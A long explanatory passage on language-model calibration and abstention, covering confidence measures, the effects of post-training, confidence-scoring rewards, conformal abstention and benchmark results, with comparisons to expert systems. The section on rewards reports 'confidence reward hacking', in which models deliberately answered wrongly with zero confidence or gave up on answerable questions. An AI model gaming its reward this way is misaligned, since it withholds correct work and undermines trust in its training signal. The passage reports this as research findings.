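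A common measure of the improvement is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of one of Guo's networks, which sorted images into 100 categories, from about 16.5% to 1.3%.

The correction, like Program B's probabilities, is reliable only for data similar to the data used to check it. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers on increasingly distorted images and found that those well calibrated on ordinary images were often no longer well calibrated on distorted ones.

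### Why predicting text rewards calibration

A language model first learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it gives every possible next token a probability. Its penalty, called log loss, is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Like the Brier score, log loss is lowest on average when the probabilities are accurate.

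Suppose a phrase continues with "Canberra" 70% of the time and with "Sydney" 30% of the time. A model that gives these probabilities has an average penalty of 0.61. If it gives 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the average penalty rises to 0.76, because the model loses more on the 30% than it gains on the 70%. Language models also see much of their training text only a few times, so they have less opportunity than image classifiers to memorize examples and become overconfident.

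However, the model learns how often words occur in text, not how often claims are true. If 30% of writers named Sydney as the capital of Australia, a perfectly calibrated text predictor would give "Sydney" a probability of 30%. If most writers made that mistake, it would give "Sydney" a higher probability than "Canberra".

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that Anthropic's larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. A model's confidence in answer B is the probability it assigns to the token "B".

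### Four sources of confidence

A free-form answer does not come with a single number of this kind. The substitute that takes the least extra computation is to combine the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which the model computes anyway. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, their product, 0.36, is the probability of that exact wording. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean, here 0.71, or its inverse, perplexity.

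Token probabilities measure confidence in the wording more than in the claim. A model may divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", so that each has a low probability even if the model gives almost none to any other city. Companies also do not always make these probabilities available. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) could use them in *I-CALM* with an open Llama model, but not with GPT-5 mini or Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

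Kadavath and colleagues avoided the problem of wording by asking the model a second question. They gave it its own proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true, and compared the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False". If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the confidence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. This method takes one more short run of the model and still requires access to its token probabilities.

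Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes as part of its answer, such as "90% sure". It takes only a few extra tokens and works with any model that produces text. But the model generates it the same way as any other text, and ordinary training does not require it to match the token probabilities or how often the model is correct. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models for answers and confidence on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The models' expected calibration errors ranged from 49% to 84%. On MedQA, a multiple-choice medical test, the larger models' calibration errors were close to zero, so a model's calibration on one kind of question is weak evidence of its calibration on another.

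Another method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and see how often the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) refined this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their method groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates the entropy of the groups, where pₖ is the share of answers in group k:

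entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose a model gives ten answers when asked the year of a treaty. If all ten give the same year, the entropy is 0. If eight agree and the other two differ from them and from each other, it is 0.64, and if the answers split four, three and three, it is 1.09. If the answers were not grouped by meaning, ten different wordings would have an entropy of 2.30 even if they all gave the same year.

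Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and a program also has to compare their meanings. The method catches errors that vary between attempts, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that it misses consistent ones. A model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it in all ten answers, which gives an entropy of 0.

Researchers can also look for confidence in a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, study the parts of each layer that earlier research has linked to stored facts. They measure how much these parts contribute to the layer's output, how far the parts turn the internal vector from which the model predicts the next token, and whether the change points in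 the model's most common direction. A large contribution suggests that stored knowledge shaped the answer.

Estimating a model's confidence from measurements of its internals requires access that companies rarely give outsiders for their best models. It also requires questions with known answers to convert the measurements into an estimate. A falsehood stored in the model could also shape an answer as strongly as a fact.

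Another option is to train a separate model to judge the answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-14B, an open model, on 8,000 answers to trivia questions from the TriviaQA collection, each marked right or wrong. On new TriviaQA questions, a filter based on the original model's "True" and "False" probabilities let through answers to 20.2% of questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The trained judge let through 30.9%, with 14.5% wrong. But on questions from another collection, NQ-Open, the judge scored worse than always abstaining would have, so this correction, like temperature scaling, did not transfer reliably to different data.

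### How post-training changes confidence

Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This can distort the token probabilities. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B 0.4, and these are the true chances that each is right. If it chooses between them with these probabilities, it will be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If it always chooses A, it will be right 60% of the time. A reward for right answers therefore pushes the probability of A toward 1, which makes the model right more often but overconfident in A, whose chance of being right is still 0.6.

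OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that GPT-4's expected calibration error on a set of multiple-choice exam questions rose from 0.7% before post-training to 7.4% afterward. Kadavath and colleagues had already found poor calibration in models trained by reinforcement learning, but a temperature adjustment largely corrected it, so the training had made the probabilities too extreme without destroying the information in them.

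*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares post-training methods on the same data, using the small model Qwen3-4B. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict example answers with the same log loss as pretraining, produced well-calibrated confidence. It also corrected the confidence of a model whose earlier training had ended with reinforcement learning. Further reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy only by raising accuracy, and the model's probabilities remained too extreme.

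Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so their confidence can change along the way. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics problems in three ways:

- supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions by a larger model
- reinforcement learning with a reward for right final answers
- on-policy distillation, in which the small model writes its own solutions and learns to match the larger model's probabilities for each token

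They measured confidence by how concentrated the next-token probabilities were. Before the reasoning, they tested whether this confidence was higher on problems that the model would go on to solve. After it, they compared a majority vote among all the model's solutions with a vote among only the most confident 10%. The table gives averages over four sets of problems:

| Training | c statistic before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions voting | Accuracy, most confident 10% voting |
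|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The model trained by reinforcement learning had a c statistic of 0.32, which is worse than chance, so it tended to start more confidently on problems it would fail. But the measure uses only the first token of the solution, and a model may learn to begin every solution with the same stock phrase. After reasoning, the same model had the most useful confidence of the four, and filtering by that confidence raised accuracy by 5.4 points.

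Li and colleagues tracked how these differences changed as the solutions progressed. With reinforcement learning, the model's confidence in right and wrong solutions was about equal at first and separated once it had committed to an approach. With distillation, confidence was higher in right solutions at first but higher in wrong ones later. With supervised fine-tuning, the gap stayed fairly steady, which made confidence most useful for stopping bad solutions early. Stopping low-confidence solutions to save 70% of the tokens raised the supervised fine-tuned model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 18.8% to 26.9%.

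A program can exploit this by using confidence only from the part of a solution where it is informative. For the model trained by reinforcement learning, ignoring the first 60% of each solution raised the best average to 63.5%. Some of these differences may be chance, since an AIME has about 30 problems, each worth more than three percentage points. The experiment covers only mathematics and one small model. Li and colleagues write about calibration, but their tests measure discrimination, because a concentration score is not a probability that could be too high or too low.

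### Rewards that score confidence as well as correctness

If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the confidence a model states has no effect on its reward. Mehul Damani and colleagues at MIT changed this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) by subtracting a Brier penalty. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, a model that states a confidence of q receives:

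1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer

−q² for a wrong answer

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The model maximizes this for a given answer by stating q = p, which leaves p². Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Without the 1 for a right answer, the scheme would encourage deliberately wrong answers. The best expected reward for an answer with probability p of being right would be −p(1 − p), which is −0.21 when p is 70%. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0, the highest reward available.

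Damani and colleagues observed this kind of failure when they kept the reward of 1 for a correct answer but replaced the Brier penalty with a log penalty. On a toy multiple-choice task, the model learned to name an invalid option nearly every time and state a confidence of 0, which gave it almost perfect calibration but zero accuracy. With the Brier penalty, its accuracy was 34.4% and its expected calibration error was 2%.

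*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains the difference by noting that the Brier penalty can never exceed 1, while the log penalty has no limit. A later comparison shows that this is not quite the right condition. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained small models with many different rewards. These are some of their results for Qwen2.5-3B, where c is the stated confidence:

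| Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Accuracy, easy text questions | Accuracy, hard text questions | Accuracy, easy math problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| −(1 − c)² | −c² | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 + ln c | ln(1 − c) | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| c | c + ln(1 − c) | 61.1% | 19.2% | 33.1% |

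The fourth row doubles Damani's Brier penalty. This penalty is also bounded, yet the model stopped trying to solve any of the math problems. Its best expected reward for trying is 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below 0.5, so a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a higher reward. On the text questions, the model gave such answers selectively, losing about a sixth of its accuracy on the easy ones and more than half on the hard ones. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. In the last row, the penalty for a wrong answer is unbounded, but the best expected reward still rises steadily with p, so deliberately wrong answers don't increase the model's reward.

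"Unknown" with a confidence of 0 may be an honest answer to the text questions that lacked the passages needed to answer them. But the model trained with the doubled penalty also gave up on questions it could have answered, since the model rewarded for correctness alone got 21% of the hard questions right.

A reward can also make a model more cautious by penalizing overconfidence more than underconfidence. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Under Damani's reward, stating either 90% or 50% lowers the expected reward by 0.04 compared with stating 70%. Under the reward in the last row, stating 90% lowers it by 0.13 and stating 50% by 0.05. Tan and colleagues found that cautious rewards like this usually made models less overconfident, as the theory predicts. But the theory describes only the incentive. The cautious reward gives a model no reason to fail on purpose, yet the model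 trained with it solved only 33.1% of the easy math problems, 20 percentage points less than the model trained for correctness alone.

These rewards also need an answer key. Tan and colleagues assume each answer is completely right or completely wrong, and note that marking errors can carry over into the model's confidence.

### A score for every threshold

Wu and colleagues use the formula in the table's last row as a measure of confidence, which they call the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS). BAS uses the familiar penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is the threshold for answering, but averages the result over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A model with a stated confidence of s answers at every threshold up to s. A right answer therefore earns s, and a wrong one earns:

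−∫₀ˢ t/(1 − t) dt = s + ln(1 − s)

A wrong answer lowers the score by 0.19 at 50% confidence, 1.40 at 90% and 3.62 at 99%. For the 200 patients at the invented hospital, Program B, which uses the test and is always 90% confident, scores 0.67. Program A, which answers "not ill" with 70% confidence for everyone, scores 0.34. A model that always abstains or states a confidence of 0 scores 0.

All twelve of Wu's models scored below zero on SimpleQA, so a user who relied on their stated confidence would have done better, on average across the thresholds, to ignore the models. On problems from two years of the AIME, GPT-4o answered 11.7% correctly and had a BAS of −5.06, about what a model with the same accuracy would score if it stated 99.9% confidence in every answer. The open model GPT-oss solved 75.0% of the problems and scored 0.57.

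Expected calibration error can hide a few extremely confident mistakes that BAS makes visible. But a handful of such mistakes can dominate the BAS average, and a single wrong answer with a confidence of exactly 1 makes that average negative infinity. BAS also gives every threshold equal weight, while a hospital might want to weight the high ones more.

Wu and colleagues could often improve the scores without retraining. One method asked the model for several candidate answers with a probability for each, which made it consider alternatives before stating its confidence. Another used questions with known answers to adjust stated confidence to more realistic figures, much as temperature scaling does for image classifiers.

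### Stating the penalty in the prompt

A simpler approach is to tell the model the penalty for a mistake. In their I-CALM prompt, Zong and colleagues ask for a confidence level and state a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". They also list five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. If p is the probability of being right, answering has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" when p − (1 − p) > 0.4, or p > 0.7.

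A model can lower its error rate simply by refusing more often, so Zong and colleagues made it guess whenever it had abstained. This showed whether it had abstained on the right questions. They tested the prompt on PopQA, which contains many questions about obscure subjects. The results for GPT-5 mini are below, with the last column worked out from the announced payoffs:

| Method | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Payoff per question |
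|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 97% | 53.3% | −0.05 |
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29.0% | 22.0% | 0.45 |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 0.37 |
| I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 0.34 |

The I-CALM prompt greatly reduced the number of wrong answers, but the model did not follow the payoffs well. If it had answered only when its chance of being right was above 70%, fewer than 30% of its answers would have been wrong. Never answering would have earned it 0.40 per question, which is more than it actually earned.

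GPT-5 mini was the exception among the three models in the main test. Zong and colleagues scored each model by adding the share of would-be errors on which it abstained to the share of would-be right answers it gave, then subtracting 1. On this measure, I-CALM beat the best alternative that answered equally many questions by 28.7% on average. The plain instruction to say "I don't know" also had unpredictable effects. GPT-5 mini did well with it under the announced payoffs, but the Llama model abstained on 99.8% of the questions.

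### What conformal abstention guarantees

Conformal abstention chooses a threshold using questions with known answers, and comes with a mathematical guarantee. Xu and colleagues' version works with any score of a model's uncertainty, including perplexity:

1. Run the model on n questions with known answers and record its uncertainty on each.
2. Decide what share of future questions the model should answer, 1 − α.
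3. Set the threshold τ at the recorded uncertainty that ranks (1 − α)(n + 1) from the lowest, rounding up.
4. Answer a new question only if the uncertainty is no higher than τ.

Suppose the model's uncertainty has been measured on 999 questions, and it should answer half of those that follow. The threshold is then the 500th lowest of these uncertainties, and the chance that the model will answer a new question is between 50% and 50.1%. This assumes that the questions are exchangeable, so that the new question's uncertainty is equally likely to have any rank among the others. The guarantee does not yet cover whether the answer will be right.

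For that, Xu and colleagues derive a second bound. Let c be the number of calibration questions that the model got right, and 1 − β roughly the share of those below the threshold. Then:

P(right, if answered) ≥ (1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) × c/n

If the model got 400 of the 999 questions right, and 320 of those 400 were below the threshold, the bound is about 64%, almost the same as the observed rate of 320 right among the 500 answered. If the uncertainty score were useless, only about 200 of the 400 would fall below the threshold, and the bound would be about 40%, the model's accuracy on all 999 questions. The method can't separate right answers from wrong ones any better than the score does.

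The bound is less strict than it looks, because the proof treats c/n, the model's accuracy on the sample, as its true accuracy. With 400 right out of 999, the true accuracy could easily be 37%, which would lower the bound to about 59%. Xu and colleagues report that accuracy stayed above the bound in their test on a small Gemma model. When they used their measurements of internal activations as the score, answers were right 75.0% of the time on average across six datasets.

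Another form of conformal abstention limits the probability that a model both answers and is wrong. A model that rarely answers can meet this limit even if many of its answers are wrong. For example, a model that answers 10% of questions and gets half of those wrong gives wrong answers to only 5% of all questions, so it meets a 5% limit.

Both forms give an average over many questions, not the probability that a particular answer is right. They also hold only when users ask the same kinds of questions as those in the sample. If the 999 questions came from trivia quizzes and the next one comes from a hospital, the 64% no longer applies.

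### The leading models in late 2026

Independent tests now record how often leading models abstain. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point, and an abstention counts as zero, giving a score between −100 and 100. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A later ranking put GPT-6 Astra first with 44, a point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. In late 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. The company has removed questions that had become too easy, so easier questions do not explain the gain.

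The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. The rest are abstentions and partial answers. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model, 68%. Its score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, a hallucination rate of roughly two-thirds. Gemini 4 Carbon was much better at abstaining when it did not have the right answer. Its hallucination rate was 11%, which together with its score implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong.

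Which model is preferable depends on the cost of a mistake. The table applies different penalties to these estimated shares:

| | Right | Wrong | No penalty for a wrong answer | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 59 | 54 | 45 |

The last column assumes that the models would behave the same way under a higher penalty. Fable 5.1 might abstain more often if the prompt stated that penalty.

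*Behold Mythos!* reports the same pattern in Fable 5.1's predecessor, Claude Fable 5, which came first in the overall score but 15th for avoiding hallucinations. A low hallucination rate, in turn, does not imply that a model answers most questions correctly. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in the latest ranking, 4%, but it was not among the top three overall, so it cannot have answered more than about half of the questions correctly. In the earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. It is a tiny model that seldom gave a wrong answer when it lacked the right one.

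These figures measure abstention, not calibration, because the benchmark does not collect confidence estimates from the models. In one of Anthropic's own tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, teams of experts used the model to plan biological research. Anthropic's report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes the model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because it overestimated how original small variations on existing work were. Fable 5.2, the version for general use, is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. A reward like Damani's would be hard to apply here, because there is no answer key for how original a research idea is.

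## Which expert-system failures recur in large language models

MYCIN's builders also had no correct values to check against, since nobody could verify a certainty factor (CF) that mixed how likely an infection was with how dangerous it was. But an expert system and a language model can show the same fault for different reasons, so a remedy that works for one may do nothing for the other.

Language models also differ from expert systems in ways that could remove old failures or create new ones. They have no fixed vocabulary, so they accept any question. They cover most subjects, so no manual can list everything outside their scope. Their token probabilities and activations carry some information about whether an answer is right, whereas MYCIN had only a crude test of whether it knew a fact.

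| Expert-system failure | In language models | Cause in expert systems | Cause in language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent evidence counted as independent | Recurs | The combining formula could not record a shared source | Answers come from one model, or from models that make the same mistakes |
| A number without a fixed meaning | Recurs in part | Experts put likelihood, danger and doubt into one number | The model writes the number as text, and it shifts with the prompt |
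| Confidence cut off from action | Does not recur; this failure is new | None: the program applied its cutoff every time | No separate step compares confidence with a threshold |
| Unnoticed edges of the domain | Recurs | The program had no entry for what it lacked | The model often registers the gap but answers anyway |
| Reliance on the user to know the limits | Recurs, on indirect evidence | Builders left common sense to the doctor | Users ask about subjects they don't know, and models tend to accept their premises |

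### Agreement counted as independent evidence

A common way to check a language model is to ask it the same question many times, or to ask several models, and trust the most frequent answer. Agreement is strong evidence only if the errors are independent. Henrion's radio listener also assumed independence, but the Chernobyl reports all came from one telephone interview.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much repetition helps. They gave 15 open models 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate and collected about 2.5 million answers. They measured each error in powers of ten and split it into the model's overall bias, the error that all its answers to that question share, and the error of the single answer. If N answers are averaged, the expected squared error is:

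μ² + A + B/N

Here μ is the overall bias, A is the variance of the shared errors across questions, and B is the variance of the individual errors. Only the last term shrinks as N grows. For the median model, A made up 91% of A + B, so averaging thirty answers reduced the typical error by 1.7%. If the answers had been scattered independently around the truth, averaging would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

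For a given question, the thirty answers were independent of each other, meaning that one answer's deviation from the model's average did not predict another's. But the average was wrong. Running a contaminated sample through the hospital's machine thirty times would likewise give readings that vary independently around the wrong value.

After copies of a model had debated a question for three rounds, the spread of answers within a team had fallen by 93%, but the error they shared had hardly changed. The near-unanimous final answers therefore looked more reliable than they were.

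Votes on multiple-choice questions can mislead in the same way. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed runs in which models answered each question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority was wrong in 48% of those. Ding shuffled the options and found that some of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the list.

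GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and answered without a long chain of reasoning, so newer models might behave differently. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the effect of reasoning on two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without it, using the same weights. The study measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. Reasoning raised this rate from 38% to 51% for the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems, and raised it in all ten comparisons across models and datasets. Reasoning also made the models right more often. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were correct fell by a factor of 2.7, so voting lost little of its value overall, but disagreement between answers was less likely to reveal the remaining errors.

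Asking different models is better than asking one model repeatedly, but the benefit is smaller than it would be if models from different companies made independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies.

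Models that have nothing in common can still make the same mistake more often than they would by chance, because a tempting wrong option can attract them all. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, checked for this in models that judge which of two responses is better. They adjusted for how difficult each question was for a group of weaker models. On their main dataset, the adjustment barely changed the average correlation between the errors of leading models.

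A standard formula converts such correlations into a number of independent judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten small open models used as judges, whose errors had a correlation of 0.21, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. If three judges with 92% accuracy made independent errors, their majority would be right 98% of the time. The majority of these three was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than a single judge.

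Adding weaker judges increased the panel's independent information much more than its accuracy. By the formula, six leading models counted as 1.9 judges, and their majority was right 90.0% of the time. Adding five small models raised the count to 3.8 judges, but the majority was right only 91.5% of the time, still less often than the majority of the three judges above. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not reveal which one.

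Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Shared errors also matter when models' answers aren't combined by voting. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each used a model to rank the same job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. An applicant rejected by all 20 might reasonably mistake the rejections for independent judgments.

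This failure recurs in a different form. MYCIN's combining formula assumed independence, whereas a language model's user introduces the assumption by counting votes. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that similar training text, features of the questions and mistakes in the answer key could all produce the shared errors, though removing suspect answers made little difference in their data. An engineer can at least measure the correlation between errors on questions with known answers before deciding how much weight to give each vote, but MYCIN's builders had no comparable records for 120 organisms.

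### Numbers whose meaning depends on the wording

Like a certainty factor, a language model's stated confidence can be hard to interpret. A prompt can ask directly for the probability that an answer is right, but Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* that models often report something else. They asked 14 models a question, then asked for a confidence level in a second message, with the instruction to report 0 if the first reply had contained no factual answer. When a model had declined to answer, it reported 0 in between 6.9% and 79.6% of cases, depending on the model.

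Claude 5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Haiku mostly gave confidence values such as 95% to 98% after declining to answer. Şenol and colleagues suggest that these values express confidence in the decision to decline. If so, "95%" after an answer means the answer is probably right, while "95%" after a refusal means the model probably had no answer to give. MYCIN's experts made a similar substitution when they gave their final belief in a conclusion instead of the change in their belief.

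A model's token probabilities can change meaning too. In Althoubi's experiment, with reasoning off, the smaller Qwen3 model's answers were more likely to be right when they had a higher probability, but with reasoning on, they were more likely to be wrong. A program that used these probabilities to decide whether to trust an answer would have to reverse its rule whenever someone turned reasoning on or off.

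Abstention is just as sensitive to the prompt. Moon gave 12 small open models the same 500 factual questions with different instructions. All but one of the prompts in this table told the models to answer only if they had at least a 75% chance of being right:

| Instruction | Average abstention rate |
|---|---|
| Threshold rule in its original wording | 20% |
| Same rule, stated as a points penalty | 24% |
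| Same rule, first paraphrase | 35% |
| Same rule, second paraphrase | 10% |
| Original rule, plus a request to be brief | 9% |
| Permission to abstain, with no threshold | 55% |
| Original rule, plus "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 91% |

The questions and the models' knowledge were the same in every row, and most of the prompts implied the same threshold, yet abstention ranged from 9% to 91%. The last instruction both names a way to abstain and restricts the form of the reply. The restriction is unlikely to explain the increase, because a request for brevity lowered abstention.

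Models also respond differently to the same instruction. In the experiment by Zong and colleagues, a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain led a Llama model to answer almost no questions, but Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite still answered 70% of them. An abstention rate therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and changing one sentence in the instructions may change how two models compare.

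Expert systems used confidence numbers that had no fixed meaning, and this failure recurs only in part in language models. Unlike MYCIN's certainty factors, a language model's stated confidence refers to a claim that is right or wrong, so engineers can measure and correct its calibration for one prompt and one kind of question. But they need to measure it again when the wording changes, because the model generates the number as text, with no fixed definition behind it.

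### Confidence that does not govern the answer

MYCIN's inference engine applied its 0.2 certainty cutoff without exception, although the cutoff took no account of how much harm a mistake would do. Moon's study tested whether a language model also applies a threshold stated in its prompt.

The 12 models had 3 to 8 billion parameters and came from four families, with three stages of post-training for each family. The prompt gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above t. A model can follow this rule even if it misjudges its own knowledge. If its beliefs do not depend on t, it should never answer more questions as t rises, or answer a question at t = 0.9 that it declined at t = 0.5.

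The models failed both tests. When the threshold t rose from 0.5 to 0.9, average abstention fell from 24% to 19%, although a stricter threshold should have raised it. With the added "I abstain" line, abstention stayed between 91% and 93%, which is weaker evidence because it had little room to rise. On average, the models made inconsistent decisions on 13.5% of questions across five thresholds, and one model did so on 40%.

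To test whether the models lacked a usable estimate of their chances of being correct, Moon supplied one. The prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. If that probability was 70%, for example, the rule was to give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and withhold it at 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the average was 0.04. It rose to 0.18 when the prompt posed the same choice without any question or answer, so some models could apply the rule a little better in the abstract than to their own answers. The test is less conclusive for two of the model families, because they gave considerable weight to their own estimate instead of the one in the prompt.

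Larger models respond more to the threshold. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 when Moon supplied the probability, but its abstention on its own answers rose by only 3.4 percentage points between the lowest and highest thresholds. Kalai and colleagues had tested four leading models with the same rule, and all four abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, however, they still answered too often for their accuracy, and each scored less than it would have by never answering. The finding that models barely respond to the threshold therefore applies to small models, not the leading ones.

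Moon then had a program, instead of the model, decide whether to answer. In a separate chat, the model judged whether its answer was correct. The program converted the probabilities of the two reply options into an estimated chance that the answer was right, then applied the threshold to that estimate. It answered 46% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. At 0.5 it scored clearly higher than the models did with the "I abstain" line. But when Moon calibrated the program on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, whose questions are often more obscure, it did worse at 0.75 than never answering. Like MYCIN's engine, the program always applied the threshold, but its estimates could be inaccurate.

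Training a model to follow the rule did not make it do so reliably. A model that Moon trained on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold not used in training. At 0.75 it answered about 1% of questions, but more than 93% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the same added sentence still stopped it from abstaining.

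One failure is new to language models: a model's confidence in an answer may not determine whether it answers or abstains. An expert system had separate parts for its conclusions, their certainty factors and the program that compared those factors with a cutoff. A language model uses the same process to write an answer or "I abstain", and no component compares its confidence with a cutoff unless engineers add one.

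### Questions past the edge of the domain

MYCIN rejected the name of any bacterium it had no entry for, but it gave dangerous advice about cholera, which it did recognize. A language model lacks the first protection because it can process any name. Şenol and colleagues tested what models do instead, using 3,000 questions of four kinds: questions about people, places and works that do not exist; questions about events after the end of the model's training data; questions about obscure facts; and questions about a detail that the researchers had blacked out of a document.

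Their measure of epistemic honesty runs from 0 to 1, with 30% of the score for declining or hedging, 45% for avoiding flatly stated falsehoods, and 25% for calibration on the answers given. The 14 models ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet. On invented names alone, scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. Training can evidently give a model something like MYCIN's refusal, though only some models have it.

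Models that recognized one kind of limit did not always recognize another. Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on invented names and eleventh on blacked-out documents, while Amazon's Nova Pro ranked tenth on invented names and first on blacked-out documents. Leaving calibration aside, an abstention adds 0.75 to the score and a correct, unhedged answer adds only 0.45, so a model would score higher by declining an obscure question it could have answered.

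Questions that look ordinary but lack essential information are a closer counterpart to the cholera case. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who reports a prescription of 5 mg per kilogram and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. The benchmark's more than 35,000 questions, drawn from 20 datasets, cover missing context, unclear intentions, false premises, outdated information, matters of opinion and questions with no established answer. A second model judged whether each response avoided a definite answer, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time on a sample.

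The 20 models' results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to close to zero on MediQ, where medical cases lack necessary details. Larger Llama models were hardly better at abstaining than small ones. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that training for reasoning made abstention worse. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary assistants they were built from. Abstention fell even on mathematics problems from which the researchers had removed necessary information. Letting one of the models reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions but did not improve its abstention, and sometimes lowered it.

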